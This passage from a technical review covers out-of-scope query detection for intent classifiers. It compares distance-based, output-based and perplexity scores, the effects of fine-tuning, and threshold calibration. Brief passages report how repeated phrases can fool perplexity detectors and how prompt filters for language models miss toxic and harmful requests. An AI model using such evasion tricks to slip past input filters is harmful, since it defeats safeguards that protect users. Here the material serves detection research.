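Here v is the average variance over all directions, I is the identity matrix and α is 0.1. Every direction then has some variance, so the inverse exists. With five examples per intent, shrinkage raised AUROC on ROSTD to 94.4%, slightly above the energy score's 93.9%. On CLINC150, where five examples of each of the 150 intents give 750 queries, shrinkage added half a point, and the energy score did about as well. A bank with four intents would therefore need shrinkage much more than one with 150.

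When Talur and colleagues increased the number of intents from 3 to 20, the distance from an out-of-scope query to the nearest intent's average representation fell by 20%, because there were more averages it could be close to. This is one reason distance thresholds transfer poorly between classifiers.

### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

The average of a label's representations can be far from all of its training queries. Suppose customers ask for their balance in two ways, "how much money do I have" and "am I overdrawn", and the representations form two clumps, at −3 and 3 on some axis. The average is 0, where there are no training queries. A query at 0 would have a smaller Mahalanobis distance than any real request for a balance, so it would be scored as more familiar.

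Nearest-neighbour scoring makes no assumption about how the representations are distributed, so it has no distribution to fit. The operator scales every training representation to length 1 and stores them all. A new query's unfamiliarity score is its distance to the k-th nearest training query. With k = 1, one mislabelled training query can give low scores to all the queries near it. A larger k guards against this but works badly for small intents. If "report lost card" has five examples and k is 10, even a typical request about a lost card is scored by its distance to an example of some other intent.

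Baran and colleagues compared this score with seven others on a RoBERTa classifier of news headlines. This score had the highest AUROC on all eight sets of unfamiliar text. On headlines from news categories outside the label list, its AUROC was 80.1%, compared with 77.6% for energy and 74.2% for top probability. On tweets, it was 92.9%, compared with 84.8% for energy.

Once all vectors have length 1, distance and cosine similarity carry the same information:

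‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

Ranking queries by distance to the k-th nearest neighbour therefore gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity to it. Another cosine score needs less computation because it compares the query only with the average vector for each label. The score is 1 minus the highest of these similarities. This method stores one vector per label and needs no covariance matrix, but it treats all directions alike, as Euclidean distance does, and this was the weakness of Euclidean distance in the results of Podolskiy and colleagues.

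Cosine similarity ignores the length of a representation. That could lose information, since Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to have shorter representations. For a trained RoBERTa the loss is probably small, because the average representations of the intents in CLINC150 differed in length by only about 1%.

Xu and colleagues split each intent into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, as a compromise between storing one average per intent and storing every training query. For each cluster they store a centre, the variance of each dimension and a radius, which is the average distance of the cluster's training queries from the centre plus λ standard deviations. A query's score is its smallest ratio of distance to radius across all clusters, and they flag the query if the score exceeds 1. Their encoder is MiniLM, a small sentence-embedding model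 with 22 million parameters and 384-dimensional representations. On CLINC150, Banking77 (a dataset of 77 banking intents) and a set of programming questions, their out-of-scope F1 was between 0.85 and 17 points higher than that of earlier methods.

This boundary is strict. The paper sets λ to 0.5 on CLINC150. If distances within a cluster followed a normal distribution, about 31% of the cluster's training queries would lie outside its radius, though some would fall inside another cluster's. The paper's tests treat a share of the known intents as out-of-scope, which makes out-of-scope queries common and favours a strict boundary. A bank where nearly all queries are in scope would probably want a larger λ.

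### Virtual-logit matching

Virtual-logit matching, which Wang and colleagues proposed for images in 2022, combines the representation with the logits. Fitting it means finding the principal directions, those in which the training representations vary most. The part of a new representation that lies outside these directions is its residual, with length r. Multiplying r by a constant α, chosen to make typical values comparable to the largest logits, gives the logit of an imaginary extra label. The unfamiliarity score is that label's softmax probability:

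p₀ = exp(αr) / [exp(αr) + Σ exp(z_i)]

This ranks queries in the same order as αr + E, where E is the energy score at a temperature of 1. The method therefore adds a penalty to the energy score for leaving the directions that the training queries occupy. In the three-intent example, the jazz and credit-card queries had log-sum-exps of 2.01 and 6.65. If their residuals gave virtual logits of 3 and 1, the extra label would get 73% of the probability for the jazz query and less than 1% for the credit-card query. The joint-account request might have high logits because of its banking vocabulary, but a large enough residual would still get it flagged.

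In tests by Baran and colleagues, the method nearly matched nearest neighbours on unseen news categories (79.9% against 80.1%). It did worse than plain top probability on long film and business reviews (90.6% against 96.6% for the film reviews). But it did well on another set of film reviews that were only about ten words long, like the headlines the classifier was trained on. Text length may therefore be part of the problem, but the settings could be too, since Baran and colleagues kept the values recommended in the original image paper.

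### NNK-Means

Nearest-neighbour scoring stores every training query. Running k-means on the whole training set and storing only the cluster centres can reduce storage. NNK-Means (non-negative kernel means) extends this approach by letting several centres describe one query together. Shekkizhar and Ortega developed it in 2022 to summarise data, and Gulati and colleagues adapted it to detect unfamiliar text.

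Suppose there are two centres, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two new queries, at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both queries are 0.63 from their nearest centre, (0, 1), so k-means gives them the same score. NNK-Means approximates each query with a weighted sum of the centres and does not allow negative weights. The first query lies between patterns in the training data, and 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) matches it exactly. The second lies outside those patterns and would need a weight of −0.6 on (1, 0), so the closest allowed approximation is 0.8 × (0, 1), which misses the query by 0.6.

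Fitting looks for M centres, the columns of a matrix D, and a matrix of weights W that together reproduce the training representations X as closely as possible:

minimise ‖X − DW‖², with all weights at least 0 and at most k non-zero weights per query

The algorithm alternates between two steps. In the first, it holds the centres fixed, finds the k nearest centres to each training query, and chooses the weights θ that minimise

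J(θ) = ½ θᵀKθ − θᵀk_q

where K holds the similarities between those centres and k_q their similarities to the query. The second term rewards weight on centres that resemble the query. The first penalises weight on centres that resemble each other, so near-duplicates tend to get a weight of zero. In the second step, the algorithm holds the weights fixed and moves the centres to reduce the total error.

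To score a new query, the operator repeats only the first step and takes the lowest value of J. This is half the squared reconstruction error minus a term that is the same for every query if each has a similarity of 1 with itself. The two example queries score −0.50 and −0.32, so the second is less familiar. Reconstruction error is high for unfamiliar queries, so a query has to be flagged if its error is above the threshold and accepted otherwise. The decision rule that Gulati and colleagues print is reversed, since it accepts queries at or above the threshold.

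Choosing M in advance is awkward, so they also propose an entropy-constrained version that starts with many centres and prunes them. After each round of weighting, it calculates p_i, the share of all non-zero weights that fall on centre i. It then makes weight on rarely used centres more expensive by adding a penalty to J:

−λ Σ θ_i log p_i

A centre with few queries assigned to it gets a larger penalty in the next round, so even fewer queries are assigned to it. When p_i reaches zero, the algorithm deletes the centre. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, but log p_i is negative, so a plus sign would favour rarely used centres, contrary to the behaviour the paper describes. The algorithm switches off the penalty (λ = 0) for the last two rounds of fitting and for scoring.

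Neither version uses the labels, so a query halfway between "pay bill" and "check balance" could get a low error even though neither label fits. A class-wise version fits separate centres for each label and takes the smallest error.

Gulati and colleagues tested all of these on a fine-tuned sentence encoder. For 20 Newsgroups (online discussion posts on 20 topics) and Banking77, they trained on some of the labels and treated the rest as unfamiliar. The table gives AUROC in percent.

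| Score | Newsgroups, 25% of labels known | Newsgroups, 75% known | Banking77, 25% known | Banking77, 75% known | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 72.6 | 83.9 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 97.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 75.6 | 75.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 97.8 |
| Nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 78.5 | 82.3 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 97.9 |
| k-means | 78.8 | 83.2 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 97.9 |
| NNK-Means | 79.2 | 82.2 | 93.4 | 92.6 | 98.2 |
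| NNK-Means, entropy-constrained | 79.1 | 81.9 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 98.2 |

NNK-Means or one of its variants reportedly came first in five of seven settings, but this counts four versions of the method, against two of k-means and one of each other competitor. The margins over nearest neighbours and k-means were mostly a few tenths of a point. The lead over nearest neighbours reached about 4 points only on newsgroup posts with an encoder that had not been fine-tuned. The advantage of distance scores over energy was clearer, as every distance score in the table beat energy on both intent datasets, by 2 to 5 points on Banking77.

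Mahalanobis distance did badly on the newsgroups, where a topic such as items for sale covers very different posts and a single average describes it poorly. Intents are narrower, and Mahalanobis distance did about as well on them as the other methods.

Results on images also suggest that distances are the safer choice, though they don't always score higher. Wisell and Sekeh found that Mahalanobis distance scored 93.1% on the nature photographs where energy scored 98.5%, and 79.6% on the microscope images where energy fell to 43.6%. On a second, harder collection of tissue images, Mahalanobis distance scored 53.5%, which is close to guessing.

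### Storage and speed

The main argument for NNK-Means is that it needs less storage. Gulati and colleagues report that on CLINC150 it stored 2,000 centres, 87% fewer than the 15,000 training queries stored for nearest-neighbour scoring. On the newsgroups with a quarter of the labels known, the entropy-constrained version ended with fewer than 100 centres and a similar AUROC, using 95% less storage than ordinary NNK-Means and 97% less than nearest neighbours.

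For CLINC150, with 768 numbers per representation and four bytes per number, the scores need roughly the following:

| Score | What the operator stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine to label averages | 150 vectors | 0.5 MB |
| Virtual-logit matching | principal directions and α | up to 2.4 MB |
| Mahalanobis | 150 averages, one covariance matrix | 2.8 MB |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus an overall average and covariance | 5.2 MB |
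| NNK-Means | 2,000 centres | 6.1 MB |
| Nearest neighbour | 15,000 vectors | 46 MB |

Mahalanobis distance needs less storage than NNK-Means unless pruning removes more than half of the centres. Even 46 MB is small next to the encoder, whose 82 million parameters take about 330 MB at the same precision. Storage becomes a constraint for classifiers with hundreds of thousands of training texts, because the nearest-neighbour store grows with each text.

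The speed-up of up to 11 times is also relative to nearest neighbours. Scoring the 5,500 test queries of CLINC150 on a graphics processor took 7.01 seconds with nearest neighbours, 0.64 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.59 with entropy-constrained NNK-Means, excluding the time to run the encoder. The saving is about 1.2 milliseconds per query, which a chatbot user would not notice, though it adds up at high volume. The class-wise version of NNK-Means took about 86 seconds because the code processed the 150 intents one at a time, and it was slightly less accurate on CLINC150 than the version without labels.

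### Which layer, and how to combine the tokens

An encoder splits the query into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes one vector per token at each of its layers, 12 in the standard BERT and RoBERTa models. A distance score needs one vector per query, so the developer has to choose a layer and a way of pooling the token vectors.

Studies differ in which vector they use to represent a text. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, took the vector of a special token at the start of the text, from the second-to-last layer. Gulati and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in that layer. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaged over both tokens and layers. The argument for including earlier layers is that the last ones keep mostly what the classifier needs to choose a label, while a query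 may be unusual in some other way. A difference of half a point between two papers' Mahalanobis results may therefore come from the choice of vector.

BLOOD measures how sharply a layer's output changes when its input changes slightly, on the theory that these changes are smoother for familiar text. It did poorly in the tests by Gulati and colleagues, where its AUROC on CLINC150 was 87.1%, about 9 points below that of top probability.

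Averaging a text's tokens can hide what is unusual about it. *AP-OOD* (2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. *AP-OOD* therefore learns a set of directions and, for each one, computes a weighted average that emphasises the tokens pointing that way. It then compares each weighted average with the corresponding one for the whole training set. If the weights are all equal and there are as many directions as dimensions, the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance. It requires some training but leaves the encoder unchanged.

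On a model that summarises news articles, this reduced the average FPR@95 to 4.7%, compared with 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens and 60.6% for nearest neighbours. The reduction was much smaller for a translation model, from 77.1% with the best earlier method to 70.4%. Neither model was a classifier. The benefit would probably be smaller for a ten-word banking request than for a news article, because one unusual word affects the average of a short text far more than the average of hundreds of tokens.

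### Whether fine-tuning helps

Training a classifier usually means fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights of a pretrained encoder. Researchers disagree about whether this helps distance scores.

Podolskiy and colleagues found that fine-tuning consistently improved detection. In their plots of CLINC150 queries, in-scope and out-of-scope representations looked almost the same before fine-tuning and clearly different after.

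Uppaal and colleagues found that RoBERTa detected out-of-scope text almost perfectly without any fine-tuning. They used 20 Newsgroups as the in-scope data and seven other text collections as out-of-scope data. Mahalanobis distance on the original encoder had an AUROC of at least 99% in every case, compared with 94.5% to 98.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that the original encoder puts each collection in its own cluster, while fine-tuning splits the in-scope cluster into one cluster per label, and out-of-scope text ends up in the gaps between them. Detection got worse as fine-tuning continued, and in one comparison AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass over the data to 91.9% after ten.

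These tests were easy, however. One of the seven collections was CLINC150, and almost any method can distinguish its one-line voice commands from newsgroup posts. The result reversed when Uppaal and colleagues held out some categories of a single news dataset, so that familiar and unfamiliar headlines came from the same source. Mahalanobis distance scored 55.0% without fine-tuning, barely better than guessing, and 87.7% with fine-tuning.

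In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested both situations, using four pairs of datasets for each. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

| Score and encoder | New labels (semantic shift) | Known labels, new source |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 88.5 | 72.3 |
| Mahalanobis, original | 74.2 | 93.3 |
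| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned | 89.5 | 72.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, original | 78.7 | 92.7 |
| Top probability, fine-tuned | 77.8 | 65.5 |

To find the cause, they also trained RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of short film-review extracts and tested at intervals how well its representations still revealed a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Performance on both tests declined during training, as did the detection of longer reviews from another source, while accuracy on sentiment rose. Length alone would have separated the two sources, which averaged 19 and 230 tokens. Training methods that preserve more of the original encoder helped somewhat. With the most effective one, the detector accepted 60% of texts from a new source instead of 81%, still twice the original encoder's 30%, and detection of new labels got worse.

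So the dispute is mostly about what the detector should catch. A bank that wants to flag the joint-account request and accept the piggy-bank one should use the fine-tuned encoder, which separates intents and has lost some of its sensitivity to style. For this bank, the "deterioration" is partly an advantage. The original encoder would be better at catching text that doesn't belong in the channel, such as a pasted legal letter, but it would also be more likely to flag customers who write unusually.

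Sentence-embedding models have extra training that places texts with similar meanings close together. Xu and colleagues got their results on intents without fine-tuning one. But Gulati and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, which raised the AUROC of nearest neighbours from 69.1% to 81.4% on the newsgroups with half the labels known. A classifier in use already computes the fine-tuned representation, so it makes sense to try that first.

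Chen and colleagues combined the distances from both encoders into one score, GNOME. Its average FPR@95 across their tests was 8 percentage points lower than the best earlier method's. GNOME requires running a second encoder on every query, which takes far more computation than most of the distance calculations.

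## Which unfamiliar queries the scores catch and which they miss

How well an unfamiliarity score works depends at least as much on the kind of unfamiliar text as on the score. Baran and colleagues tested eight post-hoc scores on several kinds of text. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for three of the scores. Both classifiers were RoBERTa models, one trained to sort headlines into seven news categories and the other to sort long film reviews into positive and negative.

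| Classifier | Unfamiliar text | Top probability | Energy | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | Other languages | 95.1 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| News headlines | Business reviews | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| News headlines | Tweets | 74.8 | 84.8 | 92.9 |
| News headlines | Headlines from ten unseen categories | 74.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| News headlines | Random words from the seven known categories | 59.0 | 60.1 | 67.6 |
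| Film reviews | Business reviews | 76.0 | 74.9 | 97.5 |

### Text on another subject or in another language

Text in nine foreign languages was among the easiest to detect, but top probability still missed a good deal of it, with an FPR@95 of 29.3%, compared with 7.6% for energy and 1.4% for nearest neighbours. Baran and colleagues treat familiar text as the positive class in their precision-recall figures, so their FPR@95 is presumably the share of unfamiliar text accepted.

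A change of subject was also fairly easy to detect. Classifiers trained on newsgroup posts about one subject (computers, politics or sport) were tested on posts about the other two. Virtual-logit matching had an AUROC of 97.3% to 98.6%, nearest neighbours 95.3% to 97.6%, and top probability 89.8% to 95.7%. The gap was wider in FPR@95, which was 28% to 61% for top probability and 6% to 16% for virtual-logit matching. A question about sports teams sent to a banking assistant is a similar change of subject, so a score that uses the representation should usually catch it.

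Some scores that worked on images failed on text. KL-matching compares a query's probabilities with the average probabilities for each label, and DICE keeps only the most influential weights in the final layer. Both did worse than plain top probability on all eight sets of text on which Baran and colleagues tested the headline classifier. When the familiar posts were about computers and the unfamiliar ones about politics, DICE had an AUROC of 34.6%, so it usually rated a political post as more familiar than a computer one. Untuned settings may partly explain these results, as with virtual-logit matching.

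### Unsupported requests on a familiar topic

Headlines from unseen news categories were much harder to detect because they share their source, length and much of their vocabulary with the familiar ones. Top probability had an FPR@95 of 82.3%. Of the eight scores, virtual-logit matching had the lowest FPR@95, at 71.5%, which still means accepting most of the unfamiliar headlines.

News categories overlap, which may make this test harder than it should be. The classifier put only 82.4% of familiar headlines in the right category. Arora, Huang and He ran a similar test on the same collection of headlines in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They also trained a simple word-count model on examples of both familiar and unseen categories, an advantage a real detector would not have. Its AUROC was still only 72.0%, compared with 78.9% for top probability. On encyclopedia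 entries, the word-count model reached 99.6% and top probability 88.8%, so the words there contained clear evidence that top probability did not pick up.

Intents tend to be more distinct than news categories, but near out-of-scope queries are still harder to catch than far ones. Zhang and colleagues took the 15 banking intents in CLINC150, trained a classifier on ten and used the other five as near out-of-scope queries. They deliberately withheld intents that were easy to confuse with the ten they kept, so the classifier had a label for "bill balance" but none for "bill due". For Banking77, they withheld 27 of the 77 intents. The far queries were CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries. The table gives their results, in percent, for top probability with RoBERTa trained on five examples per intent.

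| | CLINC150 banking, near | CLINC150 banking, far | Banking77, near | Banking77, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy | 83.8 | 83.8 | 43.0 | 62.1 |
| Out-of-scope recall | 78.4 | 97.0 | 83.1 | 93.9 |
| Out-of-scope precision | 78.6 | 92.9 | 46.3 | 68.7 |

On CLINC150, the classifier missed 22% of the near out-of-scope queries and 3% of the far ones. The test contained 350 near queries, 1,000 far ones and 500 in-scope ones. Despite the gap in precision, the figures imply that the number of false alarms was similar in both cases, at about 75 of the in-scope queries.

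On Banking77, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall, but even this compromise was poor. With near out-of-scope queries, only 43% of in-scope queries received the right label. Ten training examples per intent raised this to 60%, while out-of-scope recall fell slightly to 79%.

Zhang and colleagues found that training RoBERTa on all the available examples did not solve the problem and instead raised its confidence on near out-of-scope queries. They also tested whether shared keywords were the cause. For each pair of intents that the classifier often confused, they found the five words that most often occurred in both, such as "bill" and "pay", and masked them in the out-of-scope queries. One question about a due date then read "I ___ to ___ what day I ___ to ___ my water ___". The classifier still labelled it "bill balance",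 with 84% confidence.

Little in the masked query suggests a balance. But "my water" probably fits a label about bills better than it fits the other nine labels, and that is enough for high softmax confidence.

Distance scores may do somewhat better on near queries. Gulati and colleagues withheld intents from Banking77 and found that distance scores beat energy by 2 to 5 points of AUROC. They didn't choose a threshold, so these figures can't be compared directly with the recall in the table.

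### Familiar requests in an unfamiliar style

Top probability is weakest when the labels still apply but the text comes from a new source. Arora and colleagues compared it with the perplexity of GPT-2, a language model they fine-tuned on the in-scope text. Perplexity is high when GPT-2 assigns low probability to a text's words. This score comes from a second model, not from the classifier.

The comparison covered 14 pairs of datasets. In the two pairs with new labels, top probability did better than perplexity (78.9% against 60.2% on news, and 88.8% against 75.4% on encyclopedia entries). Perplexity did better in 11 of the 12 pairs with familiar labels and a new source. For example, a classifier trained on short film-review extracts stayed accurate on business reviews. Perplexity detected those reviews with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 57.5% for top probability.

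Arora and colleagues explain this by dividing the features of a text x into semantic features s, which depend on the label y, and background features b, which do not. If s and b are independent, then

p(x) = p(s) p(b), but p(y | x) ∝ p(s | y) p(y)

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels out of the label probabilities. In a simulation with 200 features, the ideal classifier gave the background features zero weight, so its confidence stayed the same however far they shifted. Perplexity estimates p(x), which depends on both kinds of feature. It can therefore detect a new style, but ordinary variation in style can hide a new meaning.

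Real classifiers do not follow this scheme exactly. When Arora and colleagues switched to a larger RoBERTa, top probability distinguished business reviews from long film reviews much better than before and nearly matched perplexity. They suggest that the larger model learned some background features.

Scores based on the representation can also detect a new style, because an encoder may retain background features that the final layer ignores. In tests by Baran and colleagues, with a classifier trained on long film reviews, nearest neighbours had an FPR@95 of 15.1% on business reviews, compared with 92.3% for top probability. But this advantage varied with the training text. When the classifier was trained on short extracts instead, the AUROC of nearest neighbours on business reviews fell to 87.8%, and its FPR@95 was 81.0%. The score must have ranked the least familiar 5% of the short extracts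 as less familiar than most of the business reviews.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also got weak results when they used a fine-tuned encoder to detect text from new sources, so operators shouldn't assume that a fine-tuned representation will detect a change of source.

### Scrambled, edited and repetitive text

Baran and colleagues made fake headlines from random words in the seven known categories, and these were the hardest text for the headline classifier. Nearest neighbours had an FPR@95 of 85.7% on them. They conclude that such classifiers still largely treat a text as an unordered bag of words. Fake headlines from the unseen categories were easier to detect than real ones, with an AUROC of 88.7% against 80.1%. Both results may occur because words drawn from a whole category are more typical of it than the words of a single headline. A garbled voice transcript such as "checking much balance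 my how" would probably pass as a balance request, and that label would be correct.

Small changes of meaning are also hard to detect. Arora and colleagues used film reviews that annotators had edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. On these reviews, top probability had an AUROC of 63.7% and perplexity had one of 53.5%. They count this as a semantic shift, but "positive" and "negative" still cover the edited reviews, so missing one does harm only if the classifier mislabels it. A small edit to a banking query can be worse because it can move the query out of scope. An assistant that makes transfers can handle "send money to my son" but may not handle "get money from my son".

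Classifiers can also be confident because they rely on shortcuts. For example, those that judge whether one sentence follows from another often treat shared words as evidence that it does. Arora and colleagues tested one on sentence pairs in which nearly all the words matched but the second sentence did not follow. Top probability detected these pairs with an AUROC of 55.0%. Perplexity reached 98.3%, probably because the pairs came from a few templates.

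Perplexity has its own weakness because language models assign high probability to repeated phrases. Adding "and true is true" five times to the unfamiliar pairs lowered its AUROC to 19.6%, so the altered pairs usually looked more familiar than in-scope text. Someone could use this kind of repetition to evade detection.

### Abusive and dangerous requests

Energy was among the scores that did badly on toxic text in *Trust The Typical*, a paper about filtering prompts to language models. The paper also applies nine other scores to embeddings from a general-purpose encoder, using about 40,000 harmless prompts as the familiar data. Its results therefore show how the scores perform without a classifier fine-tuned on intents.

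In this paper, FPR@95 is the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones. It was above 87% for all nine scores on all six collections of toxic text. One score had an AUROC of 10.6% on a set of hate speech, meaning that it rated the hateful text as more familiar than the harmless prompt in about 89% of pairs. The scores did better on requests that violated policies about computer code, where the best two wrongly flagged 36% and 37% of harmless prompts.

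The paper's own method compares each prompt with its neighbours in the embeddings of three encoders. It reduced false alarms to 2.0% and 3.5% on two collections of offensive tweets, but the harmless prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant, so the method may partly have distinguished tweets from instructions. It did much worse on two collections of harmful questions that often read like ordinary ones, flagging 78% to 88% of harmless prompts. A fraudulent request in ordinary banking vocabulary would probably be just as hard to catch.

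### New classifiers and separate gates

Some methods that train a new classifier report much better results on intents. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) feeds the output of two frozen sentence encoders into a small network with an extra out-of-scope label. It trains this network on the same two kinds of artificial example that Zhan and colleagues used, blended representations and unrelated text (here, questions from a reading-comprehension dataset). The system accepts a query only if the probability of some known intent reaches a threshold, set at 0.7.

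With a quarter of the Banking77 intents known, DROID had an out-of-scope F1 of 96.6%. Xu and colleagues report 94.0% for their multi-cluster gate. Both papers give 86.6% for DA-ADB, an earlier method that trains a boundary around each intent.

These three figures are not comparable. Rashwan and colleagues add CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to every test set. For Banking77, these queries are far out-of-scope and so easier to catch than the withheld banking intents. Xu and colleagues divide each dataset into training, validation and test data in the ratio 6:1:3. Yet most of their figures for earlier methods are identical to two decimals, so at least one paper must be comparing its method with results from a different test. *DROID* also gives the same figures for top probability on CLINC150 and on StackOverflow, a set of programming questions, which looks like a copying error.

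When most test queries are out of scope, out-of-scope F1 also makes a detector look better than it is. DROID scored 96.6% on the Banking77 test, which had 760 in-scope queries and 3,520 out-of-scope ones. Flagging every query would have scored 90.3%, with 100% recall and 82% precision. DROID is still far more useful than that, because its F1 on the known intents averaged 85.0%, while flagging everything would score zero on them.

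The artificial examples may not be the main reason for DROID's results. Rashwan and colleagues report that the number of examples made little difference to out-of-scope F1 on CLINC150 and Banking77. In a separate comparison on Banking77, they replaced one of DROID's two encoders, which they had adapted to unlabelled dialogue text, with a general one. This made a much larger difference, lowering out-of-scope F1 from 95.6% to 89.8% and F1 on the known intents from 90.8% to 65.6%. If the adapted encoder is the main reason, distance scores might benefit from it too, without any artificial examples.

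Better out-of-scope detection can also come with worse classification of in-scope queries. With three quarters of CLINC150's intents known, Xu and colleagues report an out-of-scope F1 of 87.1% for their system, compared with 86.0% for DA-ADB. But their system had lower overall accuracy (79.8% vs. 87.4%) and lower F1 on the known intents (66.3% vs. 88.4%). They attribute this to the small models that label the accepted queries, though the gate's strict boundary could also contribute. A bank whose customers mostly ask supported questions would be worse off with this system, as tested, than with DA-ADB.

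*Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) also depends on artificial examples. It trains an ellipsoid around each intent. Known queries make the ellipsoid expand, and blends of queries with different labels make it contract. These blends are a reasonable stand-in for out-of-scope queries that fall between known intents, but they are less likely to help with a question about a due date, which may fall well inside "bill balance".

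### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues argue that no refinement of these scores will fix such misses, because the scores do not measure whether a query is in scope. Output scores measure how undecided the classifier is between its labels, and distance scores measure how far the query's representation is from those of the training data. An out-of-scope query can score low on both, and an in-scope query can score high.

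Their evidence on distances comes from images. They trained a small network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped so much with the cats' that Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. To estimate how much of the error was unavoidable on larger networks, they trained a linear model on the representations of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with examples of both, the model could not separate them completely. Overlap still caused an error of more than 5% in the largest network they tested on a difficult set of images.

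Much of the remaining error came from directions in the representation that did not help with detection. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions for a given set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one set could make detection worse on another, so an operator would have to know which out-of-scope queries to expect before choosing the directions.

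A perfect model of in-scope queries would not be enough either. Let p(x) be the probability density of in-scope queries, q(x) that of out-of-scope queries, and π the prevalence of out-of-scope queries. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a query is out-of-scope are

[π / (1 − π)] × q(x) / p(x)

A score fitted only to in-scope data can estimate p(x), the density of familiar inputs, but it contains no information about q(x), the density of unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions of standard deviation 1, with familiar inputs centered on 0 and unfamiliar inputs on 2. Ranking inputs by the true density of the familiar ones means ranking them by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Inputs at −2 and 2 then get the same score, although the one at 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Ranking inputs by their value gives 92.1%, but choosing that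 rule requires knowing which side the unfamiliar inputs lie on.

Li and colleagues also reject two common remedies. The first, combining distances with output scores, helped on some image sets but not consistently. The second is to measure uncertainty about the model itself, as Monte Carlo dropout tries to do, but this uncertainty shrinks as in-scope training data accumulate, even though out-of-scope inputs remain just as common.

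Their only test on text used BART, a language model that they trained on sentence pairs from MNLI to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time. For scores based on its output, the FPR@95 was above 95% on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, and above 92% on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences that may answer them.

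One possible reply is that a router only needs to predict whether the classifier's label would be wrong, regardless of where the query came from. By this standard, accepting SNLI pairs does no harm if the model labels them correctly, since SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, so the model's labels do not fit, and accepting 92% of those pairs is a failure.

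The twelve tests by Arora and colleagues with familiar labels and a new source give this reply some support. In the five where the classifier's accuracy fell by more than 6 points, top probability detected the new source with an AUROC of 76% to 86%. In the other seven, where accuracy fell by at most 5 points or rose, its AUROC was only 45% to 67%. Top probability therefore detected a new source mainly when the classifier became less accurate. Perplexity had an AUROC of 76% to 99% in those seven tests, so it would have flagged a lot of text that the classifier could handle. These figures measure how well the scores detect a new source, not how well they detect individual errors.

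The reply does not apply to near out-of-scope queries, however. No label is right for these queries, so accepting one of them is an error by either standard. If a request for a joint account has nearly the same representation as an in-scope query, no score computed from that representation can reliably distinguish the two. Detecting the request requires another source of information, such as a second encoder or a description of what the bank's assistant can do.

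## Setting the threshold from held-out data

A score that ranks queries well can still fail if its threshold is in the wrong place. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for services built on language models. In one test, newsgroup posts were in scope and MNLI sentence pairs were out of scope. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84%, but at a threshold meant to flag 5% of the posts, it flagged none of the sentence pairs. The pairs must have scored higher than most posts but lower than the most unusual 5%.

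### A quantile of in-scope scores

The simplest way to set a threshold needs only in-scope queries:

1. Set aside in-scope queries that played no part in training or tuning the classifier or fitting the score.
2. Compute the unfamiliarity score of each one.
3. Sort the scores and take the one that marks off the top 5%. With 200 queries, this is the tenth-highest score.
4. Flag every new query that scores above it.

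The 5% rate applies to the held-out queries, and the rate for future in-scope queries will differ. If the 200 held-out queries happen to include several oddly worded requests, the tenth-highest score will be too high and the assistant will flag fewer than 5% of later in-scope queries. If they happen to be unusually plain, it will flag more than 5%.

The size of this error does not depend on the score or the classifier. If the threshold is the l-th highest of n held-out scores, the share of future in-scope queries that score above it follows a beta distribution with parameters l and n + 1 − l. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this on images of house numbers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*. They set a threshold from each of 53 separate sets of 10,000 images, then measured the share of the remaining 520,000 or so images that scored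 above it. These shares closely matched the predicted distribution.

For a target of 5%, the formula gives these ranges:

| Held-out in-scope queries | Threshold | True false-flag rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10th-highest score | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 50th-highest score | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 2,000 | 100th-highest score | 4.1% to 6.0% |

A threshold set from 200 held-out queries could produce about 20 to 75 false flags among 900 in-scope queries. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the false-flag rate as α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the target rate and n is the number of held-out queries, so ten times as many held-out queries make the range about a third as wide. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) concludes that 1,000 held-out examples are enough for most purposes.

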